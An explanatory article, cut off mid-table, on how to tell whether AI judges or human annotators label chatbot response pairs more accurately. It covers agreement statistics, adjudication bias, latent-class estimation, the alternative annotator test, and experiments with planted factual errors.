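# Who is right when AI judges and human annotators disagree about which response is better

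## What is in dispute when a judge and an annotator prefer different responses

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini learns how to answer partly from comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, and developers train the model to produce responses like the preferred ones. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the feedback no longer has to come from humans. A second language model can compare the same two responses for a fraction of a cent. People and models often disagree, so developers have to choose which verdict to keep, and the human's isn't necessarily correct.

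The two responses form a response pair. The preference label is the recorded verdict, and the label source is the person or model that supplies it. The label source can be a crowdworker (someone paid to do tasks on an online platform, with no special knowledge of the subject), an expert with training or practice in the subject, the user who asked the question, or an AI judge (a language model prompted to choose the better response).

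### How people produce a label

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages, includes a typical case. A user asks for the name of Chris Tucker's first film. One response gives *House Party 3* (1994). The other gives *Friday* (1995), then changes the answer to *Panther* (1995). The annotator cited the actor's Wikipedia page, rated the two responses equal on relevance, naturalness and safety, and preferred the *House Party 3* response on truthfulness and overall quality.

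Studies give annotators different options. PRIMEAPE annotators could pick either response, a tie, or "I am not sure". Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had a five-point scale from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, with "about the same" in the middle. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of answers about videos, forced a choice. Forcing a choice affects the number of disputes counted, because an annotator who sees no difference must still pick a response, and half of such picks will contradict another annotator who did the same.

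Time per item varies widely. PRIMEAPE annotators took 12 minutes on average and earned about $25 an hour, but that time covered five verdicts and a written reason for each. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study of AI judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues paid $20 for 20 questions, which they put at around $35 an hour. That implies about 1.7 minutes per question, each with two turns of conversation to compare. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the median time for a pair of stories ranged from 108 seconds for one annotator to 418 for another. Raters of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

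The evidence only partly supports the idea that slower labels are better. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected an AI system's suggested annotations, those who spent more time overall were more accurate. Yet the average item took 55 seconds whether the annotator got it right or wrong. More careful people may also work more slowly, so spending longer on a given label would not necessarily make it more accurate. Annotators in this study were also not comparing two responses.

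Researchers try to make up for annotators' haste with instructions and quality control. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), researchers at OpenAI screened their labelers with a test, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the research team checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. *PlaylistEval* paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, an average of $8.23 an hour. It used trivial questions for 10% of the samples and threw out the ratings of anyone who failed them. An annotator who reads every word can pass this kind of attention check and still miss a wrong date in a response.

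Most people would notice the date only if they looked it up. Under PRIMEAPE's guidelines, annotators had to use reliable sources and reject any example that needed specialized knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking. They rejected 245 of the original 2,450 pairs for these and other reasons, such as unclear instructions. The guidelines therefore exclude the cases that an unaided reader is most likely to get wrong.

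The term "human annotator" now covers a wide range of workers. The researcher Julián Posada found that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Mercor, a rival recruiter, pays generalists $50 an hour and some psychiatry specialists up to $350, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. Annotators may also be rushed, even when the pay is high. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for overruns.

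A label attributed to a human annotator does not always reflect that person's judgment. In 404 Media interviews relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, contractors said colleagues lost their places for using AI on the job. Another contractor, who had worked for several firms, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. These are a handful of anonymous accounts, and direct evidence about the people who rank responses is still limited, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). But they are a reason not to treat the phrase "human preference" in a dataset's description as a guarantee that the labels reflect people's own judgments.

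### What an AI judge works from

The judge prompt in Zheng and colleagues' study instructs the model to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to give a brief explanation followed by a code for the first response, the second, or a tie. It also tells the model to ignore length and order, but order still affects the verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time, and most of the failures favoured whichever answer came first. Mikhailov and colleagues found almost the same average, 64.8%, across twelve judge models, all from 2025 or earlier, but the rates varied widely, with 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31.1% for the small Qwen2.5-7B.

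The common remedy for position bias is to run each pair in both orders and declare a response the winner only if it wins both times. Zheng and colleagues count any other result as a tie. A tie from such a judge can therefore mean that its verdict changed with the order, but it gets the same label in the dataset as a tie from an annotator, which means that the annotator saw no difference worth recording.

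Developers can also have the judge reason before it answers. On ten math questions, each judged with the two responses in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and its solution was added to the prompt as a reference. For general questions the benefit is less clear. In PRIMEAPE, asking for reasons raised the judges' average agreement with human labels by 1.4 points when one prompt covered all five criteria, but lowered it by 1.5 when each criterion had its own prompt.

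A judge and an annotator can disagree because they had different information, and such a disagreement is little evidence of which one compares responses better. A developer may connect a judge to a search engine or let it run code, but Zheng and colleagues' judges had only the text they were given, and the PRIMEAPE judge prompts contain just the instruction, the two responses and the criteria. PRIMEAPE's annotators could open Wikipedia, and some of Zheng and colleagues' annotators could see a reference solution on math and reasoning questions.

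Judges are attractive despite all this because they are cheap. The researchers estimate that the 396,900 judge calls in PRIMEAPE cost at least $660, or roughly a sixth of a cent each. Twelve minutes of an annotator's time at $25 an hour costs $5.

### How the label reaches the chatbot

Labels act on a chatbot through a reward model, which developers train on preference labels to give any response a score. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two responses. The usual formula turns their difference into a probability:

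P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give A a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives it 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable. Suppose A is better and the reward model already scores it one point higher. A label for A then pushes r_A up and r_B down with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. A mistaken label for B pushes both scores the other way with a strength of 0.73, which is larger because the reward model had ranked the pair correctly. The chatbot is then trained to produce responses that score highly, so it drifts towards whatever the labels favoured. Measuring how much harm a given share of wrong labels does requires training experiments.

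### Right by what standard?

Calling a label "wrong" assumes a standard for which response is better. OpenAI researchers warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that comparisons between responses lack "unambiguous ground truth", especially when the two responses are similar. Studies that score judges and annotators still need a standard, and they use different ones.

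A label can be right because the preferred response passes a check, such as comparing it with an answer key, running the program, or looking up the date in an encyclopedia. The result doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but responses to many prompts contain nothing to check, and checking one claim doesn't cover the rest of the response.

A label can also be right because qualified people agree on it. This standard covers essays and advice, which have no answer key, but people can agree and all be mistaken. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, includes a response on the origin of the word "gaol" with errors that most readers would struggle to spot without reference material. The paper concludes that training on human feedback stops penalizing errors once they become subtle enough.

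A label can also be right because the chosen response gave the user what they wanted. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote on the answers, comes close to measuring this because the voter is the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* approximates it by asking participants which answer they would prefer to receive.

An invented pair of responses shows how these can differ. A parent writes, "When did the Berlin Wall fall, and why? My daughter asked and I'd like to explain it tonight."

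- Response A: "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989, after weeks of protests in East Germany."
- Response B: "The Wall fell on 9 November 1990. Thousands of East Germans had been leaving through Hungary, and crowds were marching in Leipzig every Monday. That evening an official told reporters, by mistake, that people could cross at once. So many came to the border that the guards opened the gates."

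Response A is better by a date check because B has the year wrong. The parent, who needs a story to tell at bedtime, may well prefer B. Three history teachers might reach no verdict as a panel, even if none of them is careless. One picks A because a history answer with the wrong year is a bad answer, another picks B because the explanation is sound and the year is easy to fix, and the third calls it a tie. The parent's choice might also change on learning that the year is wrong, so the user's standard depends on whether one asks before or after the user finds out.

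Conflicts of this kind turn up in real data. In 10.2% of PRIMEAPE's pairs, annotators preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. Truthfulness in particular decides fewer pairs than one might guess. Annotators called 72.4% of pairs a tie on truthfulness but only 13.8% a tie overall, which means that in at least 58.6% of pairs they found the two responses equally truthful and still chose a winner. (The rejection of specialist questions probably inflates this figure.)

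The instructions can also change which response counts as better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same pair of responses could therefore have correctly received opposite labels at the two stages.

### Counting disagreements

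The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two label sources give the same label. Its meaning depends on the number of options, because random labels agree 50% of the time when there are two and 33% when there are three. The treatment of ties can therefore change the rate considerably. Zheng and colleagues report 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people without ties and 66% with them. Human labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed with one another on 72% of two-way comparisons. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they favoured the same side as before 68.0% of the time.

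Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Take 100 invented pairs on which neither source may call a tie:

| | Annotator picks first | Annotator picks second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks first | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Judge picks second | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 = 70 pairs, an agreement rate of 0.70. If each source kept its own habits but chose independently of the other, both would pick the first response in 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 of cases and the second in 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, so chance alone gives 0.54. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

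kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35.

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa's correction for chance matters most when one label dominates. On PRIMEAPE's safety criterion, about 95% of human labels are ties. Two sources that labeled pairs at random, each calling ties at that rate and splitting the rest evenly, would agree on about 90% of pairs. An agreement rate of 92% would then give a kappa of only about 0.17.

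Both figures stay the same if you swap the words "judge" and "annotator" in the table, because they count the 30 disputed items without measuring who was right about them. Mikhailov and colleagues face the same problem. Their five best judges agree with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with the human labels (0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five give the same verdict against the human one, most often by naming a winner where the annotator saw a tie. The annotators may have overlooked real differences, or the models may share a bias. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because a single annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it, and the study counts a judge as correct when it matches that label.

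Deciding who is right requires further evidence about the disputed items, such as a known error in one response, an answer key, a source to check against, or a new reviewer's judgment. That evidence must show whether the AI judge or the human annotator is right more often when they disagree, by which standard, and on what kinds of prompt.

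## What disagreement figures reveal about accuracy

In the earlier invented example, a judge and an annotator agreed on 70 of 100 pairs. Suppose a reliable check shows that the judge was right on 20 of the 30 disputed pairs and the annotator on the other 10. The judge is then ten percentage points more accurate overall, but neither accuracy is known without checking the 70 pairs where they agreed. If both were right on 65 of those, the judge's accuracy is 85% and the annotator's 75%. If both were right on only 40, the figures are 60% and 50%.

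### The accuracy gap

Write a for the judge's accuracy, h for the human annotator's, and d for the share of items they dispute. Let s_J and s_H be the shares of disputed items on which the judge and the human are right. On an undisputed item both gave the same label, so they are either both right or both wrong. If they are right on a share u of the undisputed items, then

a = (1 − d)u + d·s_J

h = (1 − d)u + d·s_H

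Subtracting the second line from the first removes the undisputed items:

a − h = d(s_J − s_H).

In the invented example, that is 0.30 × (20/30 − 10/30) = 0.10. The identity holds whenever both sources label the same items and the standard gives each item one right label, whatever the cause of either source's mistakes.

An agreement rate limits what the two accuracies can be. If an AI judge and human annotators disagree on a share d of comparisons, their accuracies can differ by at most d. Their error rates must also add up to at least d, because every dispute contains at least one wrong label. In Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and people agreed on 85% of the comparisons without ties, so by any standard with one right answer, their accuracies were at most 15 percentage points apart. Both could have been about as high as 93% and 92%, or as low as 60% each, with the same agreement rate.

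When there are only two possible labels, either the judge or the annotator is right in every dispute, so the annotator's share of correct labels on disputed items, s_H, is 1 − s_J, where s_J is the judge's share. With a tie option, both can be wrong on the same item, so s_H can be lower than that. If they disagree on 34% of items and the judge is right on 45% of those, the annotator may be right on anywhere from 0% to 55% of them. The judge's overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 15 points higher than the annotator's to 3 points lower, so a study that allows ties has to report both shares.

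The identity also reduces the number of items that need adjudicating. If a judge with 87.7% accuracy and an annotator with 75.1% disagreed on 31% of a large set, adjudicating 100 randomly chosen disputes would measure the accuracy gap to within about 6 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Getting the same precision from items chosen at random from the whole set would take about 365, because most would be undisputed and wouldn't help measure the gap.

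### How often the more accurate source wins a dispute

Suppose there are two labels and the sources err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The judge alone is right on a share a(1 − h) of all items and the human alone on a share h(1 − a). The judge's share of won disputes is then

s_J = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

The table applies this to 1,000 items, using two pairs of accuracies from research on checking factual claims.

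| | Judge 87.7%, human 75.1% | Judge 60.5%, human 71.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 659 | 431 |
| Only the judge right | 218 | 174 |
| Only the human right | 92 | 282 |
| Both wrong | 31 | 113 |
| Judge's share of disputes won | 70% | 38% |

In the first case the judge is clearly more accurate, yet the human is right on 92 of the 310 disputed items, so a developer who always kept the judge's label would be wrong in about 30% of disputes. In the second case the judge is almost 11 points less accurate than the human but is still right in 38% of disputes. A single example of a judge catching an annotator's mistake, or the reverse, is therefore weak evidence about which of them to trust in general.

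The share of disputes won is also a poor measure of the accuracy gap. A 95% accurate judge would win 68% of its disputes with a 90% accurate annotator, about the same share as in the first column, but the gap would be 5 points instead of 12.6 and there would be far fewer disputes.

Assuming that the two sources err independently is convenient but probably wrong. Some response pairs are harder than others, and a judge may miss the same wrong date that an annotator misses. If the accuracies in the first column stay the same but both sources are wrong on 80 items instead of 31, the judge alone is right on 169 items and the human alone on 43. The judge then wins 80% of disputes instead of 70%, although the accuracy gap is still 12.6 points. Two studies can therefore report quite different win rates for the same pair of accuracies, and readers can compare these rates only after multiplying each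 by the share of items in dispute.

### Mistakes by the adjudicator

Whoever decides which label is right will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose that there are two labels and that the adjudicator picks the wrong one with probability e, whichever source supplied it. Write s for the judge's true share of won disputes and s′ for the share the adjudicator records. The judge gets credit for disputes it deserved to win and the adjudicator decided correctly, plus disputes it deserved to lose and the adjudicator got wrong:

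s′ = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e, which rearranges to s′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(s − 1/2).

An adjudicator who errs 20% of the time makes the judge's 70% look like 62% and the 12.6-point accuracy gap look like 7.6 points. An adjudicator who errs 50% of the time is choosing at random, so every comparison comes out even on average.

Random errors below that level shrink the gap but don't, on average, make the worse source look better. They also make a near-even split hard to interpret, because the sources could be equally good or the adjudicator could have been mostly guessing. The adjudicator's error rate is probably higher on disputed pairs than in general, since disputed pairs tend to be more difficult. If researchers can measure e on disputed items with known answers, they can undo the shrinkage by dividing s′ − 1/2 by 1 − 2e.

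Errors that favour one source are more dangerous. Take the second column of the table, where the judge deserves to win 38% of disputes, and let another language model adjudicate. Suppose it has some of the judge's blind spots. When the judge is right, the adjudicator wrongly sides with the human 10% of the time, but when the human is right, it wrongly sides with the judge 40% of the time. The judge's recorded share is then

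0.38 × 0.90 + 0.62 × 0.40 ≈ 0.59.

With this adjudicator, a judge that is 11 points less accurate than the human appears to be 8 points more accurate. The adjudicator errs on about 29% of disputes. If the same number of errors had been spread at random, the judge would have won 45% of disputes, and the human would still have correctly come out ahead. So the effect of an adjudicator's errors depends on whether they favor one side, as well as on how often they occur.

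Shared blind spots among language models are a realistic worry, since Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found correlated errors even among judges from different providers. Adjudication can also favour the human label, because crowdworkers who adjudicate other crowdworkers' labels may miss the same subtle mistakes. Blind adjudication, in which the adjudicator doesn't know which source gave which label, guards against favouritism towards people or machines, but not against mistakes the adjudicator would have made too.

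### Correcting only the disputed labels

A natural way to clean a dataset is to adjudicate only the disputed items and replace the human labels that turn out to be wrong. In the first column of the table, a perfect adjudicator would correct 218 of the 249 wrong human labels, a large improvement that a developer training a reward model might welcome.

Grading the judge against the corrected labels overstates its accuracy. The judge matches them on the 659 items where both sources were right, the 218 disagreements where it was right, and the 31 items where both were wrong, because nobody reviewed those. Its measured accuracy is 90.8% instead of the true 87.7%. In the second column, the same procedure gives 71.8% instead of 60.5%. The overstatement equals the share of items on which both sources gave the same wrong label, so it grows as their errors overlap more.

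Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis and use it when comparing a new diagnostic test with an established but imperfect one. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, the researchers sought further evidence on 62 discrepant results and left 34 unresolved. After this step, positive agreement (the share of the comparison method's positives that the new test also detects) rose to 95.3%.

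*Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, a study of tests for respiratory viruses, shows why the undisputed results matter. For four viruses, when two tests disagreed on a specimen, researchers ran a third and used the majority result as the reference. When the first two tests agreed, their shared result was already the majority, so neither could be counted wrong, even if both were wrong about what the patient had.

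Some researchers avoid the problem by investigating discrepancies separately from calculating the test's performance. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the findings of such an investigation but does not use them to recalculate performance.

The same bias raises the annotator's score, from 75.1% to 78.2% against the corrected labels in the first column. The judge's and annotator's scores are both 3.1 points too high, so the difference between them is still the correct 12.6 points. With a reliable adjudicator, a study that checks only disputes can support the claim that the judge is more accurate than the annotators, but not the claim that it is 91% accurate.

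To measure accuracy, researchers also have to check a random sample of the undisputed items. In the first column, about 4.4% of those items are labeled wrong, so a sample of 200 would include about nine errors. The share of undisputed items labeled correctly is u in the formulas above, and the judge's accuracy is a = (1 − d)u + d·s_J. For panels of AI judges, Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that the judges share.

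### Estimating accuracy without any trusted label

Researchers often have no answer key and no adjudicator they trust. With one judge and one annotator, many pairs of accuracies fit the same agreement rate. Adding a third source makes it possible to estimate each one's accuracy, if all three err independently.

The simplest case has two labels and sources that are equally likely to err whichever response is better. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If b is a source's accuracy doubled minus one, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection 1, sources i and j agree with probability

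a_i·a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j) = (1 + b_i·b_j)/2.

Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting one therefore gives the product of two b's. Suppose the judge agrees with each of two annotators on 68.9% of items, and the annotators agree with each other on 62.6%. The products are 0.378, 0.378 and 0.252. Multiplying the judge's two products and dividing by the annotators' cancels everything except the judge's own b:

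b_J² = 0.378 × 0.378 / 0.252 = 0.567, so b_J ≈ 0.75 and the judge's accuracy is about 88%.

The same step for either annotator gives 75%. Three agreement rates have recovered the accuracies without a single known answer.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out a general method of this kind for medical records, where several observers may describe the same patient and the true answer is unavailable. It belongs to the family of latent-class models, which treat the true label as an unobserved category. The method estimates how common each true label is and, for each source, how often it gives each label when a particular one is true. A source can thus be good at recognizing clear winners and bad at recognizing ties. The calculation goes round in a loop:

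1. Start with a guess about every item's true label, usually from the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each source's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recompute the probability of each possible true label, giving reliable sources more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose a judge with an estimated accuracy of 87.7% prefers response A, and two annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 75.1%, prefer B. If neither response is favoured in advance, the judge's label favours A by 7.1 to 1 and the annotators' labels together favour B by 9.1 to 1 (3.02 × 3.02), so A has a 44% chance of being better. If there had been only one annotator, A would have had a 70% chance.

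The method can't determine from the labels alone whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong, because the model fits equally well if the two labels are swapped throughout and every accuracy is subtracted from 100%. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote. This is reasonable for easy material, but less obviously so when errors are subtle enough to fool most readers.

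The larger problem is that the model assumes independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one source's mistake carries no information about another's. If the two annotators in the earlier example tended to miss the same things, they might agree with each other on 75% of items instead of 62.6%, even with their accuracies and their agreement with the judge unchanged. The calculation would then put the judge's accuracy at 77% and the annotators' at 85%. This reverses the true order because the calculation treats the annotators' shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

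Adding more AI judges won't necessarily help, because they may share the same errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share training text, benchmarks and alignment procedures, so their errors can depend on one another in any way. Without independent errors, Dawid and Skene's method can't produce a single estimate of accuracy, only a range that fits the data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found such dependence in practice. All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

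### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a researcher would do at least as well using a given AI judge as hiring another annotator. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and compares that person with the judge. For this test, they recommend at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

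1. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Count the proportion of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's. Call it ρ_judge. Then count the proportion on which the person's share is at least as high as the judge's, and call it ρ_human. Items on which they do equally well count towards both.
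3. Use a paired t-test to see whether ρ_judge is significantly higher than ρ_human − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the annotators are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins when researchers run several related tests.
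5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the judge matches the other annotators better than one annotator does on 25 of 100 items, worse on 15 and equally well on 60. Ties count for both, so ρ_judge is 0.85 and ρ_human is 0.75. With ε at 0.1, the difference is well beyond chance (t ≈ −3.2), so the judge wins this comparison.

Because of the allowance, ε, passing doesn't mean that the judge did better than the annotators. If a judge does worse than an expert on 25% of items and better on 15%, and ε is set at 0.2, it narrowly fails with 100 items. With 200 items and the same percentages against each of three experts, it passes. Accepting such a judge may make sense for someone who has to pay the experts, but a pass is an odd basis for overruling them in a dispute.

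MT-Bench, which comes from Zheng and colleagues' study, is the only one of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets that contains comparisons between chatbot conversations. It was also the only one on which none of the six models passed with any of the prompts. GPT-4o, with a plain prompt, did as well as or better than the annotator left out on 77% of items, yet it beat none of the three experts. Both results can hold because items on which the model and the expert do equally well raise the expert's score too. The failure is weak evidence about current judges, because the models date from 2024 and each item had only two annotators on average, which often left just one other person to compare with.

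The test's more basic assumption is that the annotators' collective view approximates the correct label. Calderon and colleagues state this explicitly and prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. If three annotators overlook a wrong date and prefer the response that contains it, a judge that detects the error and picks the other response loses to all three on that item. The test penalizes the judge for being right in the kind of dispute where an AI judge might be most useful.

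Weak annotators create the opposite risk. When they label almost at random, they agree so little with each other that a judge with little skill can match them just as well. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree, use a smaller ε when agreement is low, and label more items.

The original test also requires the same annotators to label many of the same items, which large crowdsourced datasets rarely provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how the swap changes agreement across the dataset. The judge passes if the tests rule out disagreement rising by more than 10%.

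Their simulations could measure accuracy because the researchers set the true labels themselves. With 200 items, the procedure accepted 98% of simulated judges that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. It still accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges when judge and humans leaned towards the same wrong labels. The result was similar on real data with known answers, a set of photographs that people had sorted with 94% accuracy. The procedure accepted 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

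This is good evidence that agreement can stand in for accuracy when annotators are usually right. Annotators often agree much less when they compare responses. On MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between text responses, Omar and colleagues measured human agreement of only 0.28 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. Replacing one of three human labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.24. Gemini may have picked up what the annotators have in common more reliably than a typical annotator does, but that could include a taste for longer answers or a failure to check dates. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the judge shares with the humans. They also advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because they found that a judge giving random labels starts to pass once agreement falls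 below 0.1.

Calderon and colleagues offer a variant of their test that comes closer to settling disputes. A researcher who trusts one expert's labels can treat them as correct and test whether the judge or a group of less qualified annotators matches them better. For studies of whether models outperform people on questions with known answers, Calderon and colleagues set ε, which credits the judge for being cheaper, to zero.

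## Experiments with errors planted in one of the responses

Omar and colleagues set the right labels themselves in their simulations, and researchers can do the same with real text. They take two comparable responses, put a mistake into one, and ask people and AI judges which is better. They need no adjudicator and can create as many errors as they want. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate.

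The known label only shows which response contains the planted error, though. If the responses also differ in length or grammar, which one is better overall can be as debatable as in the Berlin Wall example.

### Twelve versions of each answer

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in twelve ways. An answer could be correct, or contain one minor factual error, several minor ones, several major ones, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. GPT-4 wrote each of these six kinds in about 100 words and again in about 50. It sometimes left out the errors it was asked for, so the researchers read every answer and edited where necessary.

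Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while major ones were false facts and bad advice. In the example about stress, the answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Pairing every version with every other, in both orders, produced 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged them. The crowdworkers had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a verdict. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. These experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not selected for their knowledge of the subject, so they were closer to careful general readers than to subject specialists.

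Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Every version starts at 1000 and gains points by winning comparisons, with more points for beating a highly rated opponent. If versions A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
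|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

The cleanest comparison is between the first and fourth rows, because those answers were meant to differ only in their facts. Based on the ratings, the correct answer's expected score against the one with several major errors was 59% when crowdworkers judged, 83% for the experts, 88% for Claude-1 and 97% for GPT-4. When the flawed answer had only one minor error, all four figures were between 52% and 60%, so neither the people nor the models penalized a small mistake much.

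The experts probably did somewhat better than their ratings suggest. Each version's rating started at 1000 and could move by at most 32 points per comparison. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, which is too few for the ratings to spread out fully. This doesn't explain the crowdworkers' ratings, because each version appeared in 880 of their comparisons, which is plenty for ratings to settle.

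Length mattered more to the crowdworkers than accuracy did. The long correct answer had an expected score of 67% against the short correct one, compared with 59% against the long answer full of major errors. The crowdworkers also rated the error-filled answer above the short correct one.

GPT-4 had a similar weakness, rating long answers with several minor errors (1206) well above short correct ones (1096). Wu and Aji found some explanations that identified major errors in an answer, even though GPT-4 still preferred it to a short correct one. The judge prompt asked about level of detail as well as accuracy, so GPT-4 didn't plainly violate its instructions, but a developer who wants a truthful chatbot would not want such labels.

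A follow-up experiment helps explain these failures. Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the short correct answer (1158) above the long one with several minor errors (993). It could recognize the more accurate answer, but had given accuracy too little weight in its overall verdict. When asked about accuracy, the crowdworkers still rated short correct answers (963) about the same as short answers with several major errors (955), because they failed to find the errors.

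If the facts matter most, the experts judged better than GPT-4 when the choice was between bad grammar and factual errors. GPT-4 gave correct but ungrammatical answers a lower rating (771) than fluent answers with several major errors (861). The experts rated the ungrammatical answers much higher, 1108 to 892. In the stress example, the ungrammatical answer recommends exercise and sleep, while the fluent one recommends ten cups of coffee.

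Agreement figures would have shown none of this. Cohen's kappa between the human groups and the AI judges ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, barely better than chance. Someone who treated the human labels as correct would have concluded that GPT-4 was nearly useless as a judge, although it separated correct answers from badly wrong ones more sharply than any of the people did. The crowdworkers also barely agreed with the experts (kappa of 0.08), while GPT-4 and Claude-1 had a kappa of 0.51. Ties lowered the human figures because people chose them more often than the models did.

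Wu and Aji argue, under the heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!", that the experts' verdicts are clearly better. Their evidence supports this for quick, general-purpose annotation on Mechanical Turk, but is weaker for crowdworkers who have more time and are told to look things up. GPT-4 and Claude-1 date from 2023, so their exact ratings shouldn't guide the choice of judge today.

### Errors in a confident tone

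The crowdworkers in that experiment might have missed errors because the answers sounded authoritative. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by changing the tone of the responses and letting the errors occur naturally. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. For some responses, the models had a hidden instruction to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively"; for others, the instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic.

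Crowdworkers marked which responses contained errors. The researchers then annotated 300 of the responses carefully themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. These are the percentages of responses marked as factually wrong, leaving out those in which the model refused the request:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
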